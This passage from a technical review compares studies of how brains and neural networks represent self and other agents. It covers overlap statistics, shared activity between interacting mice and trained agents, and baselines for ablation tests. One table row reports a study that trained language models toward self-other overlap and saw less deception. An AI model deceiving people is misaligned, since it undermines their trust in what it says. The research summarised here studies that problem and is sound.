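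Independent random matrices are a poor model for this case, because training adjusts the same weights for both agents. The formula for the expected score therefore does not carry over. There is also a complication if both agents are present at once. The activity is then

y = A_F z_F + A_T z_T

and changes in Toad's state alter the measured similarity between Frog's states. The experimenter can reduce this effect by averaging over many states of Toad for each state of Frog.

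Small, crowded models are most prone to such errors. When many features share a few units, their directions overlap more, so differences in packing have a larger effect on RSA and CKA. Chance overlap is also more likely in small models. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of units. This is 0.24 for the 17 units in a layer of Wyrick's main example and 0.016 for the 4,096 recurrent units in Redman's network. For two random four-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine is 4/m, or 0.24 with 17 units and 0.001 with 4,096.

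Agents' codes can also overlap because a layer has too few units to keep them separate. A layer of 17 units can hold the four-dimensional codes of four agents at right angles, but a fifth agent's code has to overlap with the others. A researcher might mistake this overlap for a shared representation, even if training favoured keeping the agents apart. Comparing networks of several sizes would help, since overlap caused by a lack of units should shrink as units are added.

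### Activity shared between two brains or two networks

Some neuroscientists call activity "shared" when it rises and falls together in two individuals. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of both mice in interacting pairs. The recordings covered 9,006 glutamatergic (excitatory) neurons in 13 pairs and 3,331 GABAergic (inhibitory) neurons in 14 pairs.

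To find shared activity, they calculated how strongly each neuron in one mouse varied together with each neuron in the other. They split the resulting matrix C into pairs of directions:

C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

Each column of W_X is a direction in one brain's activity, and the corresponding column of W_Y is its partner in the other's. Δ contains the strength of each pair. A pair counted as shared if activity along its two directions was more strongly correlated than in time-shuffled data. The remaining activity made up each mouse's "unique" subspace.

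Shared activity accounted for about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons but only about 5% in glutamatergic ones. When a divider separated the mice, there were no significant shared directions. Coordinated movement does not fully explain the shared activity, which also reflected partner movements unrelated to the mouse's own.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two artificial agents, each with its own 256-unit recurrent network and no shared weights. An explorer earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and a chaser also earned rewards for colliding with the explorer. In a control condition, the agents could not see each other and earned nothing for collisions. The agents trained to interact had significantly more shared directions than the control agents. The difference remained when the control agents could see each other, so similar visual input was not enough to produce shared activity.

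To test whether these directions mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the top ten from the chaser's activity before the chaser chose each move. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen variance had no significant effect, but this control didn't match the information removed. The shared directions carried information about the explorer, which a chaser needs. A stricter control would remove directions that are equally informative about the explorer but less correlated with its activity.

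Activity in two networks can be correlated even if neither network has a shared representation, meaning one that encodes different agents in the same way. A chaser's unit for "I am chasing" and an explorer's unit for "I am fleeing" could be perfectly correlated while representing different things. Conversely, the chaser's network could encode the chaser's position and the explorer's in the same way even if nothing in the explorer's network varied with the chaser's activity. Testing for this would involve training a probe to decode the chaser's own position from the chaser's activity, then checking whether the same probe can decode the explorer's position from that activity.

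### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases by their identity cues and the evidence for their results. It leaves out the study of interacting mice and agents, which measured correlation between networks.

| Case | Identity cue | Test of sharing | Causal check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque premotor cortex (Chatzimichail and colleagues) | Own movement or sight of another's | Transfer and subspace overlap | None | Partly shared, mainly through neurons with matching preferences |
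| Human hippocampus (Chericoni and colleagues) | Control of the avatar; different shapes on the screen | Transfer and alignment | None | Transfer to the caught prey, reversal for the other |
| Frog and Toad (Wyrick) | Separate hopping symbols but a common distress symbol | Average activation in four scenarios | None | Units respond to both, but the common symbol could explain this |
| Two positions, summed target (Redman and colleagues) | Separate velocities, unlabelled starting positions | Maps drawn from each agent's position | Silencing by type of tuning, which does not test sharing | Nearly identical maps in the units examined |
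| Two positions, separate targets (Fang and colleagues) | Separate starting positions and targets | Mutual information | Silencing partner-tuned units, without a comparison of errors for both agents | Many units specific to one agent |
| Shared policy (Kim and Sung) | One-hot label | Plots of hidden activations | None | Overlap of unknown size |
| Othello-GPT (Nanda and colleagues) | Order of moves | Probes for colour and ownership | Adding probe directions changed the predicted moves | Role-relative |
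| Characters in stories (Prakash and colleagues) | Names and order of mention | Patching between stories | The same patching | Common procedure with a different tag for each character |
| Interacting agents (Ehrlich and colleagues) | Fixed place in each pair of symbols | Probes and subspace overlap | Belief patching closed about 98% of the gap in the main loop | A largely separate subspace for each agent |
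| Self-other overlap (Carauleanu and colleagues) | Wording of the prompt | Squared distance | Training to reduce the distance | Less deception, for reasons that remain unclear |

The causal evidence is strongest in cases where researchers changed a specific piece of information and predicted the new output. The other cases mostly show how activity is arranged. Three baselines would make those results easier to interpret.

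Shuffling the agent labels shows how large a difference between agents can arise from noise. The experimenter repeatedly reassigns "Frog" and "Toad" at random among trials with the same feature value, recalculating the selectivity ratios or interactions each time. Original values outside the range of the shuffled ones are evidence that the agent matters.

This shuffle does not give the chance level for transfer. To estimate that level, Bernardi and colleagues moved the activity for each condition to a random position while preserving the total variance between conditions, which still allows ordinary decoding but leaves no common structure to support transfer. Shuffling agent labels also gives a poor ceiling for cosine similarity, because mixing the two agents' trials in the reversed code cancels the distress signal. Splitting each agent's own trials in half and comparing the halves gives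 a better ceiling.

An untrained network shows how much overlap comes from the input and the architecture. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* applies this control to RSA by correlating each layer of 18 trained networks with the same layer of a randomly initialised one. The control network should receive the same inputs as the trained network.

Size-matched random ablation is the third baseline. The random sets should match the chosen units in variance as well as in number, to avoid the unequal disturbances in Guglielmi and colleagues' model. If r of N random ablations do at least as much damage as ablating the chosen units, the p-value is (r + 1)/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. The experimenter should record the damage for each agent separately, as in the test for a double dissociation.
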